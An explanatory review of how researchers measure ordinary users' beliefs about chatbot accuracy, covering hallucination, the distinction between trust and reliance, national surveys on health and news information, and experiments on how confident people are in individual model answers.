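# Measuring what ordinary users believe about chatbot reliability, and how those beliefs change

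## What it means to believe that a chatbot is reliable

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a software product that answers in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from huge amounts of text. Users' beliefs about how often a chatbot is right affect what they ask, which answers they check and which mistakes hurt them, so researchers have tried to measure these beliefs and compare them with chatbots' actual record. The comparison also interests lawyers, because a company that leads customers to expect more than its product delivers may have misled them.

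Much of the difficulty comes from words such as "trust" and "expect", which can each refer to several things. Readers can easily mistake a study that measures one of these things for a study of another.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text. This training favours plausible continuations, and a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) worked out which errors to expect as a result. A model learns spelling because its patterns recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date never appears in the training text, the model cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones. The researchers proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the rate of false statements after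 this first stage is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because these appear many times in the text.

Later training and tools such as web search remove many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, attribute the remaining errors partly to how developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that declines to answer. When the researchers asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, they got three different wrong expansions and no "I don't know". Good grammar and an assured tone are what a model learns most easily, so they are poor evidence that a statement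 is correct.

### Accuracy, belief, trust and reliance

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct on a stated set of questions. The term has a definite meaning only when we know what the questions are and whether refusals count. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate over all the questions, but over the questions each model answered, the newer one is right about 46% of the time and the older about 24%. Somebody who thinks the newer model is "right about half the time" is therefore close to the truth if refusals are excluded, but badly wrong if they are counted.

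A *reliability belief* is a person's estimate of how often a chatbot is right, overall or on some kind of question. If Ruth thinks her chatbot gets 80% of her questions right, that estimate is her reliability belief. *Trust* is the willingness to depend on a system, and it mixes the reliability belief with feelings about the maker, privacy and purpose. Ruth dislikes the company that makes the chatbot and suspects it of mining her conversations for advertising, which lowers her trust. *Reliance* is what a person does with the answers, such as accepting, checking or ignoring them. Ruth still accepts most of them without checking. A pollster who asked whether she trusts the chatbot would therefore class her as a sceptic, although an engineer reading her usage logs would conclude that she thinks it is reliable.

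Researchers on human use of machines have argued over these words for decades. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that covers autopilots and factory controllers as well as computers, found that some writers use "trust" to mean an expectation, others a willingness to act and others the action itself. Lee and See sorted these definitions using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes influence intentions and intentions influence behaviour, though other factors also play a part. They class trust as an attitude. The definition they describe as the most widely accepted makes it a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is an intention. On either definition, a belief about accuracy is only one of the things that contribute to trust. They also name three things that trust can be based on: performance (what the machine does),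 process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). Ruth thinks fairly well of her chatbot's performance and badly of its purpose. A single trust rating would combine these two opinions, and no one could separate them afterwards.

A user who believes a chatbot is right 80% of the time may still accept its answers unchecked, mostly because checking takes time. If a check takes five minutes and a wrong answer would waste ten, she will lose only two minutes on average by skipping the check, so she is better off skipping it. If the question is about a child's dose of medicine, the same belief should send her to a pharmacist. Her behaviour can therefore reverse without any change in her belief. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of chatbots and health information, reports earlier experimental evidence that fits this pattern, in which the complexity and uncertainty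 of a task changed how much people relied on AI systems but left their trust in them about the same.

People can even rely heavily on answers they think are poor. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who had compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students rated teaching assistants as the better source and called AI error-prone, yet said they turned to AI far more because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One who thought it "terrible at math" said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." These eight volunteers' accounts of their own habits show that people can combine distrust with heavy use, but not how common this is. Their case is stranger than Ruth's because they doubted the answers themselves, not only the company.

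Inferring belief from behaviour has another weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures in this field, points out that a record of people agreeing with an AI system does not show whether they relied on it or had already reached the same answer themselves.

### Three layers of a mental model

A figure like Ruth's 80% is usually based on a *mental model*, a working picture of what a system does, what it knows and when it fails. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) studied such models using a word game. An AI agent called WordBot gave one-word hints, and a human player tried to guess the secret word. By analysing how WordBot actually played, they identified three layers that an accurate mental model of it would need. The right-hand column of the table applies each layer to chatbots.

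| Layer | What was true of WordBot | A comparable belief about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall behaviour | It did not remember earlier rounds and rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess | "It looks things up before it answers" |
| Knowledge of topics | 35% of its hints about places were bad, against 11% of its hints about food | "It is good on history and weak on local bus times" |
| Behaviour on a single output | Some hints were synonyms of the secret word and some were antonyms | "This answer names a source, so it is probably right" |

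A belief about reliability can be about a chatbot as a whole, its answers on one topic, or a single answer. Ruth may hold one percentage for the chatbot overall, another for tax questions, and a third for the answer now on her screen. A separate research literature on beliefs about single answers focuses on the calibration gap (the difference between people's confidence in answers and the model's internal confidence) and the discrimination gap (how much worse or better people are than the model at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones).

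Gero and colleagues had 89 people play online and questioned them afterwards. Players who won less often were more likely to believe, wrongly, that WordBot remembered past games and adapted to their guesses. Playing ten rounds instead of five made no significant difference to what people believed. Because the experimenters could not control who won, it remains unclear whether understanding WordBot better helped players win or winning improved their understanding. On the topic layer, they found no significant difference between winners and losers, and suggested that the players may have seen too little of the system. That seems plausible, since ten rounds spread over several subjects give players only a few hints on each. Someone who asks a chatbot about many different subjects similarly sees little of how it handles each one.

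Telling people how the technology works seems unlikely to solve these problems. WordBot had access to a database that linked Paris with France, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, so anyone who had studied its design would have expected good hints for the secret word "paris", but it offered "city", "usa" and "plant". *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) showed 48 participants one of two videos about an AI writing assistant, whose suggestions contained planted spelling and grammar mistakes. One video explained only how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it worked. Participants who had learned how it worked tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their finished letters contained more grammatical errors. A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the main study found no sign that explaining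 how the assistant works makes people more watchful.

### Belief error, and why one number is not enough

*Belief error* is a user's reliability belief minus the chatbot's measured accuracy on the same questions. If researchers ask Ruth's chatbot 200 questions and it answers 140 correctly, its accuracy is 70%. Ruth expected 80%, so her belief error is +10 percentage points. A positive belief error means the user overestimates the chatbot, and a negative one means the user underestimates it.

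A user can be right about a chatbot's overall accuracy but wrong about its accuracy on particular kinds of question. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are obscure, and the chatbot answers 98% of the easy ones and 62% of the obscure ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is then 80%, and Ruth's belief error is zero. If she also expects 80% on each half, she underestimates the chatbot by 18 points on easy questions and overestimates it by 18 points on obscure ones. She will waste effort checking the easy answers and accept too many wrong answers to the obscure questions. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, the extent to which a person's trust reflects a system's separate abilities rather than the system as a whole.

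Products do differ this much. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that voters ask. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the test covered 151,872 answers and that accuracy varied substantially between products and between English and Spanish. The October figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises coverage by the broadcaster NPR. Across the seven products, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate on voting questions was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If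 the figures are accurate, a voter who expects 80% of such answers to be right overestimates Claude by about 13 percentage points and underestimates ChatGPT by 10.

A chatbot's reliability depends on the task as much as on the brand. Two months earlier, Huo (2026) had reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by other countries, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A reader who concluded from this that chatbots are reliable on politics would have been poorly prepared for their answers on registration deadlines. Products from the same company can also differ. In *Can you trust AI?*, a consumer test by the British organisation Which?, Google's Gemini chatbot and Google's AI overviews performed differently.

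A chatbot's reliability can also change over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot's answer changed materially from one occasion to the next. Companies also replace the models behind their products. The two OpenAI models on SimpleQA differ by 49 points in their rate of wrong answers, so a belief that was accurate for the first would be badly wrong for the second. Lee and See call keeping up with such changes temporal specificity, which is difficult for users who may not know that the model has changed.

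### What people expect and what they may expect

An expectation can be a prediction or a claim about what someone is owed. A rail passenger who predicts that the 8:15 will be late can still be entitled to expect it on time. The train's record can be used to check the prediction, but no record of late trains can refute the claim about what the railway owes its passengers. Lee and See quote a similar distinction from the sociologist Bernard Barber, between expecting competent performance and expecting others to meet their moral obligations towards us.

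A belief about a chatbot's reliability is a prediction of how it will perform, and the accuracy of that prediction does not determine what users are entitled to expect. If every voter learned that a chatbot gets a third of voting questions wrong, their belief errors would fall to zero, but that failure rate could still be unacceptable. Similarly, a user who got the idea from films that computers never err has a large belief error, but that alone does not give them a grievance against anyone. Asking people what they think a chatbot company owes them does not settle the question either, because it only measures their opinions. Deciding what users are entitled to expect requires a further premise, perhaps about what the company promised, what it charges or how much harm a mistake does. Advertising law offers one possible basis in the implied claim, a message that an advertisement conveys without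 stating it.

A good measurement of errors in users' beliefs about chatbot reliability needs, among other things, a defined set of questions that respondents know about when they give their estimates. If they are asked how often a chatbot is right "in general", one person might think of recipes and another of case law, so their estimates can't be scored against the same test. The set should come with a rule for handling refusals.

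The answers also have to be numbers, because "somewhat reliable" can't be compared precisely with a measured accuracy of 70%, and two people who choose that phrase may have 60% and 90% in mind. A question such as "out of 100 answers to questions like these, how many would be correct?" puts belief and accuracy on the same scale.

Finally, the researcher needs an accuracy figure for the system that respondents were using at the time of the survey. The accuracy test must use the same product, model, language and web search setting as the respondents. If the test was run in the spring and the survey in the autumn, they may cover different models with the same name.

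## What population surveys ask, and what people answer

A population survey asks the same questions of a sample that resembles a whole country, so it can show how common a belief is, which small experiments with volunteers cannot. The large surveys since 2025 suggest that most chatbot users think chatbots are partly reliable. The results give little idea of how reliable users think they are, because pollsters mostly offered phrases such as "somewhat accurate" and did not specify which questions the chatbot would be answering. Some of the percentages also cover a much smaller group than they appear to.

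### Who uses chatbots, and what "AI" brings to mind

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, a report by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. When asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% answered yes and 51% no.

The 2,502 people who answered no were then asked about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. In the full results from Pew Research Center, 45% called "I don't trust them to give accurate information" a major reason and 30% called it a minor one. More people cited lack of interest (60%) or worries about personal information (54%) as major reasons. Since non-users are about half the population, roughly 23% of all American adults don't use chatbots and give distrust of their accuracy as a major reason.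 Polling only users leaves these people out and makes the public look more confident than it is, but polling everyone brings in many opinions from people with little or no experience of chatbots.

Another problem is that a question about "AI" in general measures beliefs about several different things. When Gottfried and colleagues asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of people mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. In *How people are using AI while trust lags* (2026), the polling company Verasight reports one such general question. In April 2025, it asked 1,000 American adults how much of the time they could trust AI "to provide correct information". About 51% said some of the time, 29% most of the time, 9% always or just about always, and 12% none of the time.

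The last answer is almost certainly not a careful estimate of a chatbot's accuracy, because even a poor chatbot gets capital cities right. The people who chose it were probably expressing dislike of chatbots or thinking of something else. In the same poll, 38% said they did not use chatbots.

### Health information: 18% of whom?

A survey question is easier to interpret if it covers one kind of information from one kind of source and we know who answered it. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports on another Pew survey, of 5,111 US adults in October 2025. Its best-known result about chatbots is that 18% of people rate the health information from them as extremely or very accurate.

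Pew Research Center (2026) first asked everyone in its survey how often they got health information from each of seven sources, and 59% said they never got any from chatbots. It then asked half the sample "how accurate is the health information you get from each of the following?", and each person rated only the sources they used at least rarely. That left 1,057 people to rate chatbots. Of these, 4% chose "extremely accurate", 13% "very", 58% "somewhat", 18% "not too" and 5% "not at all". The first two figures add up to 17% only because each is rounded.

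The 18% is therefore a share of the people who get at least some health information from chatbots, about 40% of adults. Only about 7% of all adults both get such information and rate it highly. News coverage can make this unclear. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that more than 20% of respondents used chatbots for health questions at least sometimes, "but only 18%" rated them as extremely or very accurate. The raters also included people who rarely got health information this way, nearly half of the group, but a reader could easily mistake the 18% for a share of all respondents or of the 20%.

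Frequent users gave much better ratings. In Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026), 45% of those who got health information from chatbots often or extremely often called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. A survey taken at a single date cannot show whether good experiences raised frequent users' opinions or people with high opinions became frequent users. The overall 18% mostly reflects the ratings of occasional users, and a different mix of users would produce a different number even if nobody changed their mind.

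The survey is better evidence of how chatbots compare with other sources, because people rated all seven on the same scale. Pasquini and colleagues found that 65% of those who got information from doctors and other health care providers rated it as extremely or very accurate. The figure was 48% for major health websites, about 13% for news organisations, slightly below chatbots, and 7% for social media. The comparisons are imperfect because each source was rated by its own users, but the gap between doctors and chatbots is far too large to come from rounding or a small sample.

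The same 1,057 people also rated how convenient it was to get health information from chatbots, and 48% called it extremely or very convenient. Many people evidently value chatbots for reasons other than accuracy, as did the engineering students who relied on an AI they distrusted. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 47% of those who used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes found the information extremely or very helpful. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 18%, because the two groups of users are defined differently and because information can be helpful simply for being quick to get and easy to follow.

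### News: the errors people notice

Pollsters can also ask people whether they have seen a chatbot make mistakes. *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports on a Pew survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. A quarter of respondents got news from chatbots, most of them only rarely. Of these users, about half said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, 22% said they rarely or never did, and 29% weren't sure. A third of them found it difficult to tell what was true, 24% found it easy, and 42% weren't sure.

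The number of errors that people report depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, how much they use it, and how many of its errors they catch. Suppose Ruth and a journalist each get 20 news answers a month from the same chatbot, and four of the 20 are wrong. The journalist spots three of the errors and Ruth spots none. The journalist will tell a pollster that she sees inaccurate news regularly, and Ruth will say that she never does, although Ruth was misled more often. People can also mistake accurate news for an error, which raises the number they report.

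In the Pew survey, among people who got news from chatbots, 59% of those under 30 said they at least sometimes saw news they thought was inaccurate, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. This gap is hard to interpret because younger people may use chatbots for news more often, catch more of the mistakes, or be quicker to suspect one.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, measured errors directly. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They judged that 45% of the answers misrepresented news content and that 20% had major accuracy problems, according to a summary of the results in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. The 45% is not comparable to the "about half" in the Pew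 survey, because it is a share of answers rather than a share of people. If a chatbot made only one mistake in every hundred answers, nearly everyone who used it heavily could still have seen one.

*Trusted News*, by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, raises the same difficulty. It surveyed 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 in May 2025. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that just over a third of them trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. The BBC and Ipsos concluded that many people assume AI summaries of the news are accurate when they are not. These percentages can't establish that, though it may well be true. Someone who trusts AI to summarise the news might expect eight good summaries out of ten. The broadcasters' results suggest she is about right if only major accuracy problems count as failures, but far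 too optimistic if every misrepresentation counts.

### What people think happens when a chatbot answers

Some pollsters have asked people how they think AI works instead of asking them to rate it. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults on this question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, gives the results for every answer option. The table shows what people thought AI was doing when it responded to a prompt.

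| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a human in the background | 6% |

The reanalysis counts the second answer as correct. Regular users did no better than other people. Among them, 27% chose that answer and 44% chose the database. On another question, about how AI learns to write, 39% correctly said it had read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules.

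Believing that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could lead people to expect the wrong kind of failure. Looking up a number in a telephone directory turns up either an entry or nothing, so a person who thinks of a chatbot this way has little reason to expect it to invent a fluent answer. The reanalysis suggests that this misconception may lead users to trust answers too much. That is plausible, but the results it reports don't connect people's answers about the database with their estimates of accuracy. In the writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who had learned how the system worked were no more watchful for its mistakes.

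The answer options also have problems. Many chatbots can search the web before answering, so someone who says that a chatbot looks things up is partly right about those products, even if no database holds the exact answer. The four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who had no idea, and interviews suggest there may be many of them. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people in the United States and India lacked clear words for how chatbots produce language and fell back on "thinking" and "reading". A multiple-choice question can give such people a theory they did not have before.

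The poll's question about "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's inventions, has a different weakness in that it tested knowledge of a technical term. About 51% of people chose the right meaning, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. The reanalysis concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but Ruth could get the question wrong and still know from experience that her chatbot invents train times.

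### How the wording and the base change the result

Surveys published in 2025 and 2026 found levels of trust in AI answers ranging from 6% to 40% in Britain alone. Two of the figures in the table below come from the *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, for which the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford surveyed 12,217 people in six countries in June and July 2025. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported the lowest figure, which comes from the institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

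| What people in the UK said they trusted | Who answered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from AI chatbots, in a survey about news | All respondents | 6% | Press Gazette |
| ChatGPT | All respondents, including those who had never heard of it | 20% | Reuters Institute |
| AI to produce accurate summaries | All respondents aged 16 to 75 | Just over a third | AIB |
| AI-generated answers in search results | Only people who had seen one in the past week | 40% | Reuters Institute |

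Part of the gap arises because the institute asked about trust in AI search answers only among people who had seen one in the previous week. Only 64% of the British respondents had, so those who trusted these answers were about 26% of the whole sample, much closer to the 20% who trusted ChatGPT. Some of the remaining respondents might also have said they trusted such answers.

Brand awareness has a similar effect. Across the six countries, the Reuters Institute asked "how much do you trust or distrust the following generative AI chatbots or tools?" and 29% of respondents said they trusted ChatGPT. Another 27% had never heard of it, so about 40% of those who knew the name trusted it. Only 3% trusted Claude, but 93% had never heard of it, so the 3% almost entirely reflects how well known Claude is and is very weak evidence of how accurate people think it is.

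The gap between users and non-users can be just as wide. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 20% of people across the 48 markets trusted news from AI chatbots, including 44% of "AI chatbot users" and 17% of non-users. "Users" here must mean the 10% or so who get news from chatbots every week, because the two figures average out to 20% only if users are about that share of the sample. Far more people use chatbots for other purposes and count as non-users here, so the 44% figure does not apply to chatbot users in general.

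The answer scale also affects the results. Two surveys in the summer of 2025 asked Americans who had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in search results whether they trusted them. The Reuters Institute found that 49% trusted them and 24% distrusted them. Pew Research Center found that 53% had at least some trust in the information and 46% had not much or none. The trusting shares are similar, but the doubtful share is nearly twice as large in the Pew survey, probably because the Reuters Institute let people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted the answers, while Pew's scale divided nearly everyone into more trusting and less trusting groups. The trusting share also depends on the cut-off, since only 6% of Pew's respondents trusted the summaries "a lot".

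The reasons people give for trusting AI search answers confirm that "trust" covers more than accuracy. When the Reuters Institute asked why, speed and convenience were a dominant theme, with one person answering, "Because it's fast and saves me time". Others thought that AI "knows" more because it draws on so much data, and some said they trusted an answer only when they could check it elsewhere. The 50% across the six countries who trusted the answers includes all of these people, although only some of them were judging how often the answers were right.

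Questions about frequency come closer to measuring beliefs about reliability, but small changes in wording still matter. When chatbots had fewer users, Fortune (2024) reported a poll in which 8% of Americans thought chatbot results were always or often based on factual information. In the Verasight poll the following year, 38% thought they could trust AI to be correct at least most of the time. Opinion may have changed in between, but the questions also differed. An answer can be based on factual information and still be wrong, and "AI" includes more than chatbots.

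People's ratings presumably also depend on what they use the chatbot for. In comments to the Reuters Institute, people said they were more careful about health and politics than about casual queries. These surveys don't show how large that difference is, because they didn't ask the people who rated the accuracy of health information to rate accuracy for recipes or spreadsheets too. They also didn't ask respondents for a separate rating of the chatbot they used most. Pew's question about health information covers "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini" together, so a person who uses one product daily and has tried another once has to give a single rating for both.

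### Why "somewhat accurate" is not a measurement

The most common response in Pew's health survey, "somewhat accurate", has at least two meanings. People may mean that some chatbot answers are right and others wrong, or that each answer is roughly right but misses details. It is impossible to tell from the phrase which they meant, and the difference could be serious for a question about the dose of a medicine.

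Even if everyone meant a share of correct answers, whether they overestimated or underestimated the chatbot could depend on what share they had in mind. Suppose "extremely accurate" means that 97 answers out of 100 are right, "very accurate" 90, "not too accurate" 40 and "not at all accurate" 15. If "somewhat accurate" means 60, the average belief of Pew's 1,057 raters is about 60%. If it means 85, the average is about 74%. If the chatbot got 67% of their questions right, the same survey answers would give a belief error of about −7 points in the first case, an underestimate, and +7 in the second, an overestimate.

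Some of the 58% who chose "somewhat accurate" may have had no opinion, since Pew did not offer "not sure" as an answer. When another question asked people who got news from chatbots how easily they could tell what was true, 42% took the option of saying they weren't sure. The questions differ, but this suggests that people who don't know can end up choosing a middle option.

A question such as "out of 100 answers, how many would be correct?" would put belief and accuracy on the same scale and also show how beliefs are spread across the population. If half the public expects 95 correct answers and the other half expects 45, the average belief is 70. For a chatbot that was 70% accurate, the average belief error would then be zero, although everyone was wrong by 25 points. The half expecting 95 would accept too many of its answers, and the other half would reject too many. A verbal scale would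 show that people disagreed, but could not show how far each group was from the chatbot's actual accuracy.

People often round their answers to numerical questions to the nearest ten, and some may say 50 because they have no idea, so pollsters should offer "don't know" as a separate answer. Somebody who has never thought about the matter may invent a figure. Pollsters could easily check for this by asking later in the interview how many answers would be wrong, because a person who first said that 80 would be right and then says that 40 would be wrong does not have a settled estimate.

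## How confident people are in particular answers

Researchers can show people one chatbot answer at a time and ask how likely it is to be correct. This avoids two problems with the surveys about chatbots in general, because the reply is a number and everybody knows which question it refers to. These experiments suggest that people who know little about a subject are only slightly better than chance at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. How far people overestimate the models is less clear, since that depends heavily on which questions the experimenters pick.

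### The method and its two scores

The experimenter puts a question to the model and records its answer and its internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that answer. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so on a multiple-choice question she can read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scale them to add up to 100%. If the question has no options, she can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these figures. She then shows participants the question and the model's explanation of its answer, asks them to estimate the probability that the answer is correct, and checks the answer against the key.

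After many answers, she can score how well people's confidence fits the truth, and do the same for the model's confidence. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures whether answers turn out to be correct as often as the ratings imply. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers she rates at 80% are correct. To calculate ECE, researchers sort the ratings into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and find the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more ratings:

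$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert c_m - a_m \rvert$$

Here *N* is the number of ratings and *M* the number of bins. Bin *m* holds *n*ₘ ratings, where *c*ₘ is the average confidence and *a*ₘ is the share of answers that are correct. A perfect score is 0. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so ECE does not show whether a person overestimates or underestimates the model.

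The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) measures whether a person gives higher ratings to correct answers than to incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}} s(C_i, C_j)$$

The formula compares the rating *C*ᵢ of each of the *N*₊ correct answers with the rating *C*ⱼ of each of the *N*₋ incorrect ones. The score *s* is 1 if the correct answer has the higher rating, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 1 means that every correct answer was rated above every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct answers a person would accept against the share of incorrect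 ones as she lowers the rating she requires.

Suppose a chatbot gets seven out of ten questions right and Ruth rates every answer at 85%. Her belief error is 85 − 70 = +15 points. All her ratings fall into one bin, so her ECE is 0.15. All 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are ties, so her AUC is 0.5.

A journalist rates the seven correct answers at 100% and the three incorrect ones at 50%. Her average is also 85%, so her belief error and ECE are the same as Ruth's, but her AUC is 1. She can avoid every mistake by checking the three answers she doubts. Ruth can't tell which answers to check, and neither could someone who rated all ten at 70%, even though that person's belief error and ECE would both be zero.

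Researchers can measure the calibration gap by subtracting the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from people's, and the discrimination gap by subtracting people's area under the curve (AUC) from the model's.

### The gaps between people and models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both gaps with 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant rated 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2 had answered. These came from a pool of 350 drawn from ten subjects in MMLU, a standard test for language models that ranges from high-school to professional level. Others saw trivia questions from a pool of 336, with short answers from GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

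In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The other 179 took part in a second experiment, in which the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. The last column of the table covers ratings from the second experiment for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence.

| Model | Score | Model's internal confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
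|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people's AUC was about 0.6 for all three models, meaning they would rate a right answer above a wrong one about six times in ten. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer at least seven times in ten. The discrimination gap, which is the difference between the two AUCs, was between 0.14 and 0.19. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not do significantly better than others.

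The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, and people's errors on these multiple-choice questions came mainly from overestimating the models. The gap was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini because people's confidence and the model's were off by similar amounts in opposite directions. The model's confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy, while a good part of people's error came from overestimating that accuracy.

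Announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, UC Irvine (2025) wrote that people "generally overestimate the accuracy" of language models. That is true of the answers in the experiment, but Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, which made the trivia questions unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 questions the researchers drew them from. Someone who rated every answer 85% likely to be right, matching the model's accuracy on the full set, would have had a belief error of +22 points in the experiment. The study is therefore better evidence that people struggle to pick out wrong answers than that they overestimate chatbots in everyday use.

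### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, each answer came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign of quality.

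Length may work differently when people have to find a flaw in an argument. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking problems and asked whether each answer was correct. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers. They estimated that participants had a 54% chance of spotting a wrong answer if it was medium-length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so each estimate depends on two or three problems on average, and one unusually easy problem could have produced much of the difference.

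### How people read expressions of doubt

People notice when an answer clearly states doubt. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave the lowest ratings to explanations that began "I am not sure", higher ratings to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to those that began "I am sure". The pattern held for all three models.

The effect of a phrase can depend on what a model usually says. In an early experiment on this, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents. Both agents answered the same 30 geography questions and used moderately certain phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's…" for 20 of them. For the other ten, one agent used highly confident phrases and the other used hesitant ones. Players saw only the opening phrase, not the answer, and chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer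 up later.

Participants relied on the moderate phrases 49% of the time when the agent was usually confident and 54% when it was usually hesitant. (A table in the same paper gives 52.4% and 57.4%, also a five-point difference.) People probably treat each other similarly, since "pretty sure" sounds like a warning from a colleague who is normally certain. Measuring each phrase in isolation would miss this effect of the speaker's usual confidence.

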